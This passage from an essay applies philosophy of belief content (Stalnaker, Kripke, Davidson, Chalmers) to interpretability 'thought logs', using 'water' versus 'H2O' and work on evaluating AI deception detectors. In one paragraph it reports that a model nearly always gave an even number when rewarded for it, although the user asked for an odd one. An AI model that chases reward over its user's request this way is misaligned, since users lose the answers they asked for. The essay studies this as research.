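where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. It is 0 if the second part does no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The tools in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. "Eau" would therefore probably serve almost as well as "water", but "H2O" might not. One could test this by replacing "water" with each term in the same texts and comparing how much the score drops. A larger drop for "H2O" would suggest that the activation carries something that "water" and "eau" share and "H2O" lacks. The shared feature could be tone rather than sense, so the comparison would also need the other control pairs.

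Without such a test, the choice between "water" and "H2O" in one of these texts deserves little weight. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the texts more reliable about themes than about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the tool named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. That the model is thinking about water is a theme, but the sense in which it does so is a detail. The wording may also reflect the tool's early training on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose style persisted.

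An intervention would provide better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a text, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but the prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, the model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and added the resulting difference, odd answers became more common. A researcher could similarly change "water" to "H2O" in a description of the robot's state. If the robot then put a blue sticker on a flask it had previously left unmarked, the two descriptions would differ in more than style.

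A tool's output format can also make one name more likely to appear. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a tool that displays the concepts at a given layer as tokens. "Water" is usually a single token and "H2O" probably isn't, so "water" may be easier for such a tool to display, regardless of how the model represents the substance.

### A lie or a missing link?

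Whether a model has lied can depend on how finely we describe its beliefs. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that testing a lie detector for models requires clear examples of honesty and deception, and that labelling those examples requires claims about what the model believes. Suppose the robot's log shows a belief that flask 3 contains water, and the robot tells an inspector that none of its flasks contains H2O. If "water" and "H2O" produce the same log entry, the robot has contradicted its own belief and seems to have lied, but if it hasn't linked the names, it may have made an honest mistake.

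The sticker instructions could help decide which it was. An investigator should give them in the same conversation, because Smith and colleagues also show that a prompt can sometimes seem to change what a model believes. When that happens, a statement may be honest even though the model's answers elsewhere make it look like a lie.

### Would coarser contents be enough?

Robert Stalnaker argued, most fully in his 1984 book *Inquiry*, that the contents of beliefs are sets of possible worlds. On his account, we attribute beliefs and desires to explain action, since people tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. Beliefs that exclude the same possibilities have the same content, so if Kripke is right, the log needs only one entry for the flask. A log that records beliefs this coarsely would be shorter and might predict behaviour just as well.

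Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide some support for this. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. The model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case they used 16 prompts, which variously asked for a probability, a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single number per case, $z$, could predict the answers. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$ in response to prompt $j$, they used

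$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ depend on the prompt but not on the case. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Adding a second number per case brought no detectable improvement.

A log with one credence for each possible fact could therefore cover much of what a model believes. But Smolin and Wilder varied the task and kept the description of the case the same. Saadi and Wang's results with drug names suggest that one credence per fact wouldn't be enough for weaker models when the name changes. One could extend Smolin and Wilder's method by inferring $z$ from prompts that use "water" and using it to predict the answers to prompts that use "H2O". If this worked as well as predicting from one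 "water" prompt to another, coarse contents would be enough for that model and those tasks.

Coarse contents are a problem when a model hasn't linked "water" and "H2O". Its log should show a credence of perhaps 0.5 that water is H2O. But on Kripke's view this is true in every possible world, so its coarse content is the set of all worlds, and a probability distribution over worlds must give that set a probability of 1.

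Stalnaker's best reply is that the model is uncertain about words. It isn't sure that "H2O" names the same substance as "water", and because this is a contingent matter, it can have a probability of 0.5. Recording that uncertainty is enough to predict the missing stickers. But to predict what the model will conclude if tap water turns out to contain no hydrogen, the log must also record what the model takes each word to stand for in different circumstances, which is close to recording the words' senses.

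### Does anything settle which entry is right?

The facts about a model may not determine one correct thought log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises this problem for *interpretivist* views. On these views, an agent's attitudes are the ones that make the best rational sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson argued that incompatible interpretations can do this equally well. If so, the contents of a thought log will depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

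For example, one interpreter could say that the robot that hasn't linked the names believes that flask 3 contains water but doubts that water is H2O. Another, following Stalnaker, could say that it believes that flask 3 contains H2O but doubts that "H2O" is a name for that substance. Both would predict that the robot will revive the plant and leave the flask unmarked.

Davidson compared such choices to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The two interpreters agree that the robot won't treat the names as interchangeable, which is all someone needs to know to word an instruction. But the comparison fails when interpreters disagree about what the robot would do in some new case.

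More evidence can rule out some of those interpretations. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour as evidence, but a logging system can also use a model's activations and test what happens when they change. An interpreter can also require that beliefs relate to behaviour in a sensible way. Smolin and Wilder note that, without such restrictions, a single number could encode any behaviour. They therefore assumed that the probability of a given decision moves in only one direction as $z$ rises. They also linked $z$ to the probabilities that the models stated. For the most capable models, the formula's predictions remained accurate for subject areas and ways of framing a decision that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to fit it. There may still be more than one good interpretation, but any rival would have to predict these new cases too.

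*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or justify strict constraints of this kind. Chalmers isn't committed to interpretivism. He also discusses theories on which a state's content depends on the information it carries about the world and how the system uses it. These theories could rule out interpretations that fit the behaviour but not the internal states, although Chalmers grants that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate.

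### Are propositions the right unit?

Someone might accept all this and still doubt that a list of propositions describes a neural network well. One problem is that the list is endless. If a model believes that flask 3 contains water, then in a sense it also believes that either flask 3 contains water or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most significant ones.

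The problem also affects beliefs that nobody would want to leave out. Suppose one model has stored "flask 3 contains H2O", while another has stored "flask 3 contains water" and "water is H2O" and combines them when asked whether the flask contains H2O. A log of standing beliefs could have the same entry for both models, even though the second needs an extra step and may fail when it must answer immediately. A description of the mechanisms inside each model would show the difference.

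Chalmers accepts that a description of mechanisms will often predict behaviour better, but he thinks people would find it hard to follow and that it wouldn't give a system's reasons for acting. He proposes that a log could also record which mechanisms produced each attitude, which would distinguish these two models. He also doesn't think a system needs sentence-like parts to have beliefs. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings can be accurate or inaccurate without resembling a sentence, and Chalmers counts such states as *generalised* propositional attitudes.

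Belief reports may be more useful for some models than for others. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, a single degree of belief predicted the answers of less capable models much less well than those of more capable ones. For a model whose answers depend on how a question is worded, Chalmers suggests borrowing the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's idea of *in-between believing*. The model has no stable belief, but may have one relative to a context. An entry for flask 3 might then apply only while the conversation uses the word "water".

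Beliefs can also change during a task. Smolin and Wilder let a model begin reasoning about a case, then continued from the same point in separate runs and compared the beliefs they inferred. These beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on. A robot that begins without connecting "water" and "H2O" might connect them halfway through labelling the flasks, so each log entry needs a time, as Lewis's entries had.
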